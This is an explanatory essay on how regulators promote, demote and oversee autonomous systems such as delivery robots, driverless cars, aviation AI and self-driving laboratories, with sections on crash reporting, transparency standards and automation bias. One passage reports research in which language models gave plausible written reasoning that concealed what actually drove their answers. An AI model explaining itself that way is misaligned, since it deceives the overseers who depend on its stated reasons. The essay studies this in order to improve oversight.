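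Some departures from the approved conditions are hard to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the car may have seen too few examples in training to recognise it. Similarly, a satellite position shows whether a delivery robot has left its four streets, but not whether it has met a child on those streets in a dinosaur costume unlike anything in its training images. To detect that, the company needs a monitor that estimates how unfamiliar the camera image is.

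### Choosing what sends a system back

The permit has two kinds of trigger because the company has made two kinds of claim. It claims that the guard always stops a robot within 2.5 metres, so one longer stop disproves that claim. It also claims that robots halt on crossings at a low rate, and a single halt is very weak evidence against that.

Suppose the company has promised no more than one halt on a crossing in 2,000 deliveries, and the city has accepted this. Six robots will make about 3,600 deliveries in the month, so a fleet that barely meets that rate will average 1.8 halts. If halts occur at random, this fleet has an 83% chance of at least one, so a rule that demoted it at the first halt would usually demote it undeservedly. If the limit is five halts, the chance of demoting this fleet falls to about 4%, and a fleet that halts five times as often as promised still has about a 95% chance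 of reaching the limit.

The higher limit allows four halts without a demotion, and any of them could leave a robot in front of a bus, so somebody should investigate each one when it happens.

The city also has to decide how far to scale back the fleet. If halts are frequent because two supervisors are struggling with six robots, returning to three robots may solve the problem. If the planner misreads red lights in low sun, the city should withdraw all the robots, because a smaller fleet would have fewer accidents but each robot would be as dangerous as before.

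Withdrawing a system's freedom also needs planning. A delivery robot halfway across a road, for example, should finish crossing before it obeys an order to leave the streets. Yang and colleagues would let a robot resume work only after someone has resolved the cause of the withdrawal and renewed the robot's authority to operate.

### Permission stages on land, in the air and at sea

Among the main public schemes, California's rules for driverless cars are the most similar to the robots' permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver in the car, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. To test without a driver, a company must certify that it has tested the car in controlled conditions resembling its operating domain, and keep a communication link between the car and a remote operator. Companies must report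 collisions, and the department can suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. The permits for driverless testing and deployment date from 2018. In April 2025 the department proposed revised rules, partly to open the scheme to heavy lorries.

Tests under the first permit give incomplete evidence for granting the second, because when a safety driver takes the wheel, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The test record shows how often drivers intervened, but engineers have to estimate, usually by simulation, how many of those interventions prevented a crash.

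The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, describes four levels:

- At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions.
- At Level 1, it assists a person who decides.
- At Level 2, it decides or acts under human oversight.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

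Not every product has to move up through these levels. An AI system that helps a pilot choose a diversion airport could stay at Level 1 throughout its life.

EASA wants the evidence to match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but it would need qualification if people used that output unchecked in safety-related work. So a change in routine, such as dropping the second check on a busy day, can amount to giving the AI more freedom without anyone having applied for it.

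The European scheme is still incomplete. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that, according to Unmanned Airspace, prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the proposal also encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. For Level 3, where the person responsible may be far away or absent, EASA has so far published only exploratory guidance, in a June 2026 draft. The conference paper advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect worsening performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour, but it sets no threshold for withdrawing an approval.

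The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses early projects partly to learn. Under its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, the agency works out requirements with individual companies in documents written for each project, because AI methods and their uses vary too much to specify the required evidence in advance. It wants to begin with experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk, and with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. More critical functions would follow as experience grows.

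The FAA also limits how a system may change after approval. If a company retrains its AI on data collected in service, the new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. The agency treats AI that continues to learn in flight as a research topic. The programme that already covers the rest of the aircraft also covers monitoring the AI in service.

From experience with a drone, the FAA can learn which tests find faults and which documents are useful, but much less about the failure rate of a different AI system on an airliner. It still needs evidence about the airliner's own system, and the methods for producing that evidence are unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work done between 2021 and 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems. A joint American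 and European committee has worked on a standard since 2019. By August 2025, it had published two documents, a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) works through a safety argument for an AI system at the highest level of criticality, but only as a research example.

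The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, plans to try out its rules for autonomous cargo ships before making them binding. In June 2025, its Maritime Safety Committee agreed on a timetable under which a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026. Governments and shipping companies would then apply the code and report what they learned. The committee would use those reports to write a mandatory code, to take effect on 1 January 2032.

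In the maritime plan, the code itself goes through the stages, while the country whose flag a ship flies still decides whether to permit that ship. Staging the code gives regulators time to correct a bad rule before every country has to follow it. But careful operators are probably the most likely to adopt a voluntary code and report their problems, so their experience may look better than the whole industry's would.

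### Two proposals with demotion built in

In a self-driving laboratory, AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes six levels of autonomy for such laboratories. At Level 0, people do the work and the AI advises. At Level 1, a person approves every step, and at Level 2, the AI acts while a person watches continuously. At Level 3, the AI works alone within a strict operating domain, with a person on standby, and at Level 4, people only check on it periodically. Level 5 is full independence, which the paper describes as out of reach for now.

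A laboratory moves from Level 2 to Level 3 after completing enough operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. A safety incident or a violated constraint automatically lowers its level. It can begin to advance again only after people find the root cause and verify the correction.

Requiring "hundreds" of clean operations is a modest standard. By the formula for failure-free tests, 300 clean operations give 95% confidence only that incidents happen in fewer than one operation in a hundred. A laboratory that performs fifty operations a day could still have an incident every other day.

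The count also depends on recognising failures. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product as well as the intended compound. The two had the same mass, so the usual instrument could not tell them apart, and the system went on to the next reactions. A count of successful operations would have included this one. The laboratory responded by adding a second kind of measurement, and a promotion rule needs a similar independent check on what counts as success.

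The demotion rule also leaves it unclear whether a dangerous command should count as a violated constraint if the safety software blocks it. In another example from *Safe-SDL*, the AI planned to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would rise to 300°C, so the safety software rejected the command, and the AI planned again, adding the catalyst drop by drop over half an hour. If such blocked commands count as violations, a laboratory with a good safety layer could be demoted every week, but if they do not, it could reach Level 3 with a planner that depends on constant correction. Counting blocked commands separately, and demoting when their rate rises, would avoid both results.

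Yang and colleagues instead grade how well the evidence supports relying on a robot. Their scale runs from T0, where nobody has substantiated any claim, to T5, where people can keep a claim justified as the robot, its software and its surroundings change. At T1, a robot follows a largely fixed routine inside physical limits under continuous supervision. At T3, it can handle a complete task in validated conditions, such as picking specified objects in a warehouse, and asks for help in time when those conditions no longer hold. At T4, it can handle a defined set of failures without an immediate human response.

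A robot's level depends on five things: its capability, its safety, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and how people manage the robot in use. The weakest safety-critical factor limits the level, so a very capable robot with poor monitoring stays near the lowest level. A robot can lose its level without an accident if the evidence expires, the monitoring stops working, an incident remains unresolved, or somebody changes the robot or its operating domain.

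Neither proposal has been tested as a way of promoting and demoting real systems. *Safe-SDL* draws on existing laboratories to illustrate its safety mechanisms, but reports no trial of the promotion rule and leaves deployment results to later versions. Yang and colleagues call their scale analytical and leave each industry to set the thresholds. Until an industry sets them, two assessors could reasonably give the same robot different levels.

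### When one number covers too much

Zhu and Cai compare three laboratory systems. One plans new experiments but needs a person to move the samples. Another runs an instrument day and night but always follows the same procedure. A third coordinates several devices but asks a person to approve every scientific decision. Ranking them by autonomy makes no sense, because each is independent in a different way.

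The same level can also offer very different protection depending on how fast the process runs. Level 2 in the laboratory scheme relies on a person who watches and can intervene. That may work for a reaction that warms up over ten minutes, but *Safe-SDL* also describes a technique that heats materials above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for any observer to react.

Zhu and Cai would replace the single level with separate statements of who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions, what the physical controller can do, which constraints hold regardless of the AI, how people measure success, and who is responsible for unexpected consequences. Yang and colleagues keep a single level but assign it to a particular robot, task and setting, so the same delivery robot could have a higher level on a quiet street than in a market.

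Separate statements are more useful at a gate than a single level, because they show the city what to fix. A robot held at T2 by poor monitoring needs different work from one held there by poor vision. But residents are unlikely to read six statements about every machine on their pavement, so a single level can still serve as a summary for them, provided the permit contains the details.

### Why promotion comes more easily than demotion

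The delivery company loses money when its fleet shrinks, so it has no reason to apply for demotion, though it will prepare a careful application for promotion. The city may also hesitate to demote the robots, especially if its mayor has publicly backed them. After a few months a pharmacy may depend on them, and demotion will then also inconvenience people who had no part in the decision.

One remedy is automatic demotion, as in *Safe-SDL*. The company and the city agree on the triggers before either knows whom they will embarrass. Another remedy is to let permission expire. Yang and colleagues treat expired evidence as grounds for a lower level, so the company has to justify keeping its freedom. When the robots' permit expires at the end of the month, the city can decline to renew it without proving that anything is wrong.

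Automatic demotion gives people a reason to hide incidents. *Safe-SDL* encourages laboratories to report near misses without blaming anyone. A technician who knows that a report will lower the laboratory's level may still keep quiet, even if nobody would blame her personally. The city can reduce this temptation by using records that the company does not control, such as residents' complaints and hospital reports. It can also treat a concealed incident much more severely than a reported one. Neither measure will catch a close call that only the supervisor saw.

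### What a small stage can miss

Suppose the robots have a fault that appears about once in 5,000 deliveries. The trial of 1,800 deliveries would have had a 70% chance of missing it, and three robots would need more than eight months to have a 95% chance of revealing it. Zhu and Cai likewise argue that a few successful demonstrations in an autonomous laboratory cannot show how often rare hazards occur.

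To fix this, they propose making the stages more demanding before making them larger. Engineers first test the software on recorded or simulated data, then run the equipment with harmless materials. Next, they run supervised trials, with stopping conditions fixed in advance and enough repetitions to reveal ordinary failures. They then deliberately introduce faults, make sensors disagree and see whether the system recovers. The system gets longer unattended runs, more devices or more freedom to choose experiments only after these tests. For the delivery robots, the company would cover a camera lens or give the planner an old map on a closed course, rather than wait months for the same faults to occur on a street.

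Minor events can help as well. If each serious failure is preceded by twenty close calls, a fault that causes a collision once in 5,000 deliveries will produce a close call about once in 250. The trial would then have produced about seven close calls, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand. Yang and colleagues recommend recording such events, including tasks that a robot completed unsafely, and comparing the record with how much the robot was used and how well people were watching. Otherwise, a month with no recorded events may only mean that the robots were seldom used or that the supervisor was especially cautious.

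Some failures happen without any earlier close calls, such as a fire in a battery that worked perfectly on every previous delivery. These may first appear after the gate, in the larger fleet. The city can prepare by continuing to monitor the robots after they become familiar, and by checking now and then that the order to withdraw all six still works.

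## What each party needs to see

After the gate, the city can monitor the robots only if the company gives it information, and other people need information too. Suppose a robot halts halfway across Mill Street in front of a bus. The driver brakes hard, and a standing passenger falls and breaks her wrist. The supervisor needs to know within seconds whether the robot will move by itself, and so does the bus driver, who has no screen. Over the next few days, the city's engineer will want to know why the robot stopped, and the passenger's lawyer will want to know whether the company had ignored earlier halts. No single document could serve all of them, so the company has to plan several disclosures.

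### Grading transparency for each group

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, takes this approach. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. The definition includes designers because some information, such as how they tested the system, is not in the system itself.

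The draft names five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5. Level 1 covers what a well-designed product already has or could easily add, while some higher levels required techniques that researchers were still developing in 2021.

For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. At level 3, the user can ask a robot why it just did something, and at level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The draft does not define level 5 for this group.

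A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a buyer learns very little from the word "compliant" alone. Winfield and colleagues want the level stated for every group. The delivery company could adapt their worked example, which describes a fictional maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals.

| Group | Highest level for the hospital cleaner | Possible level for the delivery robot | What the delivery company would provide |
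|---|---|---|---|
| Users, including the supervisor | 2 | 3 | A manual, a practice simulation and a button that displays the reason for a robot's last action |
| Public | 2 | 2 | A robot that is obviously a robot, lights and sounds that indicate what it is doing, and a notice about what it records |
| Certifiers | 3 | 3 | A description of the system and how the company validated it, and a simulation model |
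| Investigators | 3 | 4 | A time-stamped log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions and the reasons for them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, a process for ethical governance, and audit trails for all three |

The cleaner's makers stop at level 3 for investigators because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. The delivery robot relies on a neural network and meets strangers in traffic, so its log should include reasons. Winfield and colleagues see value in making designers justify the levels they leave out, as the cleaner's makers do here.

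More disclosure can also do harm. The cleaner's log contains no personal data, but a delivery robot that records the street will film residents. The company could delete recordings after a day unless there has been an incident or a complaint. It might also keep some details of the obstacle sensors from the public, because a vandal could use them to trap robots.

The scheme's main weakness is that an assessor checks only whether a feature is present, so a manual qualifies for level 1 even if nobody can follow it. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it, so the company also needs to find out how people use the information.

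### What helps a supervisor decide

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which deals with what to show a person who works with an autonomous system. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model has a level of information for each, and the supervisor's screen might show them like this:

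1. **What the robot is doing.** Robot 4 has stopped on the Mill Street crossing, on its way to the pharmacy.
2. **Why.** It has detected an animal ahead.
3. **What it expects to happen.** It will probably move in ten seconds, but its confidence is low.

With the first level alone, the supervisor knows there is a problem but has to work out the cause. The second lets her check the camera and see that the "animal" is a plastic bag. The third helps her decide whether she has time to check.

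Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed team of simulated uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a plan and a backup for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. In separate blocks of missions, every participant worked with the first level of information, then the first two, then all three. With more levels, they made better decisions and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. Good performance required rejecting the agent's bad plans, so participants were not trusting it blindly.

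Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) found a less straightforward result in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*. Participants guided a simulated convoy while an agent suggested route changes, about a third of them wrong. One group saw no reasons, a second saw the agent's reasons, and a third saw the reasons with further detail. The reasons helped people reject bad suggestions, but people who saw the further detail performed worse and accepted more bad suggestions than those who saw only the reasons.

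Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022) and found that transparency was generally beneficial. It was most promising when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, and in those roles it did not add to their mental workload. But results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well the display fitted the information into the main task. The delivery company therefore has good grounds to try showing the system's reasons, but it still has to test its own screen.

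Average accuracy is a poor measure for that test. Suppose the company runs 100 drills in which the robot is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. With the old screen, the supervisor leaves the robot alone in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and overrides it in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, so she makes 84 correct decisions. With a new screen full of confident explanations, she leaves it alone in 79 of the 80 and overrides it in 8 of the 20, so she makes 87. Her score has risen mostly because she is more willing to agree with the robot, and she now misses 12 of its mistakes instead of 8.

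A good display should sometimes make her trust the robot less. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle trying to escape a pursuer, where an estimate of the vehicle's chances could help its operator. Israelsen notes that such signals can raise or lower trust, and that it was unclear how well those already built worked in practice. The delivery robot's "low confidence" message is useful only if the robot makes more mistakes when the message appears. The company can check this from its logs.

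### What a recorder adds after an accident

A supervisor needs a few words quickly, while an investigator can spend a week on a detailed record. In the draft of IEEE 7001, each transparency level for investigators builds on the one before. On Mill Street, each level would help rule out another explanation.

At level 1, a recording of the surroundings shows the robot stopping, the bag blowing past and the bus braking. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, human commands and motor movements, so the investigator can tell whether the supervisor pressed the stop button. At level 3, the log also contains high-level decisions and follows an open or industry standard. It might show that the robot stopped because the planner decided to wait, not because the guard cut the motors. Level 4 adds the reason for that decision, which was a report of an animal ahead. At level 5, the designers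 also supply tools for visualising the log.

The common format at level 3 matters because an investigator who needs the company's own software to read a log depends on the company. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such a standard existed for recorders in cars but not for robots in general. They compare these recorders with an aircraft's "black box" and think established methods of air accident investigation have helped to make flying so safe.

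A logged reason can explain an action without showing that it was acceptable. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that speeds to avoid a crash. They note that German law, when they wrote, did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation.

### What crash reports can support

A recorder helps to explain one accident, but a regulator needs reports of many accidents to find a fault that recurs across a fleet. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since June 2021, when it served an order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

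The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so handing control back to the driver just before impact doesn't exempt a company from reporting. The rules are stricter for automated driving at SAE Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2 driver assistance.

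| What happened | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking |

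The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even if it has not confirmed the details. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 a day per violation.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, but the automated vehicle need not hit anything itself. If a driverless car had stopped on Mill Street and the bus had swerved into a parked van, the car's manufacturer would have had to report the crash. In the accident described, the bus hit nothing, so the manufacturer probably would not have had to report it, even though a passenger broke her wrist.

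NHTSA has relaxed its reporting deadlines. The first order required companies to report the most serious crashes within a day. A 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for less serious ones and revised the definition of when a system counts as "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 order extended the one-day deadline to five days. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

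This is a reasonable case for a later deadline, but the case for collecting fewer reports is weaker. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises NHTSA for no longer requiring reports of Level 2 crashes when the only reason to report them was that a car needed towing. A steering fault could put many cars into ditches without hurting anyone or setting off an air bag, and the order would not require manufacturers to report those crashes.

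### Why the counts cannot rank companies

By late 2024, Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 reported fatal crashes, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Those figures do not show that Tesla's cars were more dangerous than others. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road and collected more crash data in real time.

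NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about both problems. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Some receive data automatically after a crash, while others may hear of it only if the owner contacts them. Suppose company A reports 60 crashes in 30 million miles and company B reports 20 in 4 million. A reports three times as many crashes, but its rate is 2 per million miles and B's is 5. If A hears of all its crashes and B hears of only half, B's true rate is 10, five times A's. The published counts would still make A look less safe than B, partly because A learns of a larger share of its crashes.

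Mileage would fix only part of this, since a mile on a motorway is not comparable to a mile past a school. Responding to comments on the order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declines to add mileage or near misses, citing the extra burden on companies. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" that is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation and is leaving its requirements unchanged for now.

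Collecting crash reports without mileage is defensible for finding defects. A single report of a car that failed to brake may justify an investigation, during which NHTSA can ask for the mileage. But a city deciding whether to allow more vehicles needs a crash rate, which can't be calculated without mileage. It also needs to know whether a crash happened inside the operating domain. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep that information confidential, along with the software version and the written account of the crash.

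The city can ask more of the delivery company because there are only six robots. The company would need a few minutes a month to report the kilometres driven and road crossings made. With those figures and the halts and stopping distances that the permit already covers, the city could calculate whether the robots are getting better or worse.

### When the stated reason is wrong

The log records that the robot stopped for an animal, but that might not be why it stopped. If the planner's rule is "wait when there is an animal ahead" and the log records the rule as the planner applies it, the reason is accurate for the planner but doesn't explain why the neural network mistook a bag for an animal. If a separate program composes an explanation afterwards, even the reason given for the planner's decision could be wrong. Winfield and colleagues report that the people drafting the standard disagreed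 about whether explanations were better than plain logs, because an explanation is an interpretation and can introduce its own errors.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this problem in language models. The researchers gave the models sample multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, the models justified the choice on other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. A reader who had only these explanations would have found them plausible and learned nothing about what had influenced the answers.

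An investigator should therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. The company can replay the Mill Street recording in simulation with the bag removed. If the robot now crosses, the bag mattered. If it still stops in 90 replays out of 100, the investigator should look for another cause, such as glare from the low sun, and replay the scene without it. This test doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of the network, but the simulation must reproduce what the camera saw and how the network responded.

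The objection is a good reason not to accept an explanation as evidence of safety, but it doesn't make explanations useless. "Animal ahead" gives the investigator something to test first. The supervisor has no time for replays, so she needs the camera image beside the stated reason. The run-time guard should not depend on the explanation at all.

### From disclosure to accountability

Winfield and colleagues' claim that "without adequate transparency, accountability is impossible" is slightly too strong. A law could make the delivery company pay for any injury its robots cause, and the passenger would be compensated even if nobody found out why the robot stopped. But without an explanation, the company might not be able to prevent another stop like this one.

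Transparency is less certain to produce accountability. Suppose the company sends the injured passenger the complete 40,000-line log, which she cannot read. It then sends a one-page summary, which she can read but cannot check. The city's engineer can check the summary against the raw log and footage from the bus's camera, and she finds that the company knew about four earlier halts on the same crossing. The engineer's discovery has consequences only if the city is able and willing to suspend the permit, or if a court can order the company to pay.

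NHTSA has more of what it needs than the passenger does. Its staff can interpret the reports, and it compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints from drivers. It can demand more information and act to get unsafe vehicles repaired or off the road. The agency says Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, and Engadget mentions investigations into crashes involving six companies. This is evidence that mandatory reporting leads to scrutiny, although an investigation may not lead to consequences for anyone.

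In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused, partly because checking would delay the reports and it wants to hear of a crash while the evidence is fresh. Speed matters for an early warning, but a company can leave out the most damaging facts, as Cruise did after a crash in 2023. Somebody therefore has to check serious cases afterwards, using evidence the company did not supply.

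The city could arrange this for the delivery robots at little cost. The company would send the city's engineer the raw log of every halt on a crossing within a day, and she would compare it with complaints and, where possible, bus footage. She would also have the authority to order the robots off the streets while she investigates. For everyone else, each robot could display an identification number and the city's telephone number in large print, so that a passenger with a broken wrist can report what happened without first finding out who owns the robot.

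## What human supervisors can do, and how experience changes them

Information on a screen helps a supervisor only if she is looking at it and has the time and authority to act. Some supervisory jobs meet these conditions much better than others. Experience also changes how well a person supervises, because someone who has watched a system get things right for months has less reason to keep watching.

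### Four supervisory roles

People can supervise a system closely, by approving each action it takes, or less closely, by deciding where and when it may operate.

| Role | What the person must notice | Time available | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | That a proposed action is wrong | As long as the system can safely wait | To refuse or change the action |
| Monitoring and intervening | That something is going wrong, without a prompt | Often a few seconds | To stop the system or take over without asking anyone |
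| Answering a remote request for help | What is happening around a distant machine | Seconds or minutes, depending on where it is waiting | To choose something the system may not choose alone |
| Setting the limits of operation | Patterns across many journeys, and changes in weather or streets | Hours to weeks | To restrict or suspend the service, even if that loses money |

In the trial, the three delivery robots made about sixty deliveries a day. If each delivery involved four road crossings and the supervisor had to approve every one, she would make 240 decisions a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. A slow answer harms nobody, because the robot waits at the kerb. But a van may arrive after she approves a crossing and before the robot sets off, so each approval should expire after a few seconds. And since nearly all the proposals will be right, she may start approving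 them without looking, as people who approve the actions of software agents also do.

If she monitors the robots instead, nothing prompts her to look. Suppose she watches each of the three for four seconds in turn. Each robot then goes unwatched for eight seconds at a time, during which it covers 13 metres at six kilometres an hour. She can therefore deal with problems that develop slowly, such as a robot heading towards wet concrete, but she would be too slow to save a child who steps out in front of one, so the run-time guard has to do that.

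A robot that asks for help relieves its supervisor of constant watching, but only if it recognises that it needs help. A robot that has mistaken a red light for a green one will not ask. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to answer such requests, and the number of vehicles each person can serve depends on how often the vehicles ask. If each delivery robot asks twice an hour and each answer takes three minutes, three robots keep the supervisor busy for 18 minutes in the hour. A new request, arriving at random, then has a 30% chance of coming while the supervisor is busy. With six robots the chance is 60%, and the delay matters a great deal if the robot is waiting in the middle of a road.

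The operations manager who sets the limits has the most time to decide. She can read the forecast in the morning and keep the robots indoors because of ice. But she will not be there when a limit turns out to be wrong, and she may have to explain to her employer why the company lost a day's income.

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability has to rest with at least one person who has both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it. An engineer who reads the log a week later does not meet the first condition, because they understand what happened but could not have prevented it.

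### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14. Companies that develop high-risk AI systems have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures should suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

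- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

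The delivery robot would not be in a safe state if it stopped halfway across Mill Street, so a button that cuts the motors immediately would not meet the requirement. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own approval laws, so Article 14 does not directly govern a driver who supervises a partly automated car. The list is still a useful test of any supervisor's job, but it describes what people must be able to do without setting a minimum for how often they succeed. A company could provide the manual, the display and the button and still have a supervisor who notices only half of what goes wrong. The duty to "remain aware" of over-reliance is also a weak safeguard, because people who know about the tendency are still prone to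 it.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty of supervising automation in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. The operator has to do this in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual, after a long period with little practice. She also has to watch for rare faults, which people are bad at doing for long. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so seldom intervene.

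Suppose the delivery robots get into trouble twenty times a month and the supervisor catches 95% of the cases, so she misses one. An update then cuts the cases to two a month, but she catches only half of them because she has stopped expecting any. She still misses one a month, so the update has not reduced the number that reach the public. Real supervisors may not get worse this quickly, but a company that counts only the robots' mistakes would not notice any decline.

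Automation can also hide a fault until it is hard to correct. When an engine lost power on a China Airlines flight, the autopilot compensated by lowering a wing, so the crew did not see how serious the problem was. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and went into a steep descent that badly damaged it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestions and give too little weight to other evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act when the system has raised no alarm (errors of omission). In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in an interview that they would only have reduced its power. Adding a second person does not reliably reduce the bias, since another study of pilots found no less of it when a second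 crew member was present.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues tried to measure the costs and benefits together, using 18 experiments in which people worked with different amounts of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment by how much the automation did, and compared the ranking with how well people performed. On their scale, 1 means more automation always went with better performance, −1 means it always went with worse performance, and 0 means no relation.

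While the automation worked, the average was 0.51, so more automation generally helped. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, and for people's awareness of the situation it was −0.29. The pattern was stronger in experiments where automation went from interpreting information to choosing what to do, with averages of 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure, although the −0.90 apparently comes from only two experiments. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that if people's ability to take over matters, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

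For a delivery robot at roadworks, this would mean showing the supervisor the obstacles and letting her choose the route around them, instead of showing her a finished plan. She would work more slowly on ordinary days but would probably be better prepared when something went wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that behaviour there emerges from many parts acting together and is essentially unpredictable. The objection has some force, because most of the 18 experiments used students and the averages did not account for the size of each effect. The experiments are a reason to expect some loss of performance when automation fails, but the delivery company could not use them to predict how much worse its own supervisor will perform.

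### Drivers over four weeks

Most experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to show how people change. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to observe volunteers for a month as they drove borrowed cars fitted with cameras. The cars had partial automation (SAE Level 2), so the drivers still had to watch the road.

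Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, followed 29 people around Boston who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. They measured the share of time on motorways and similar roads that each group spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that required their eyes and hands.

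| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist in each fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

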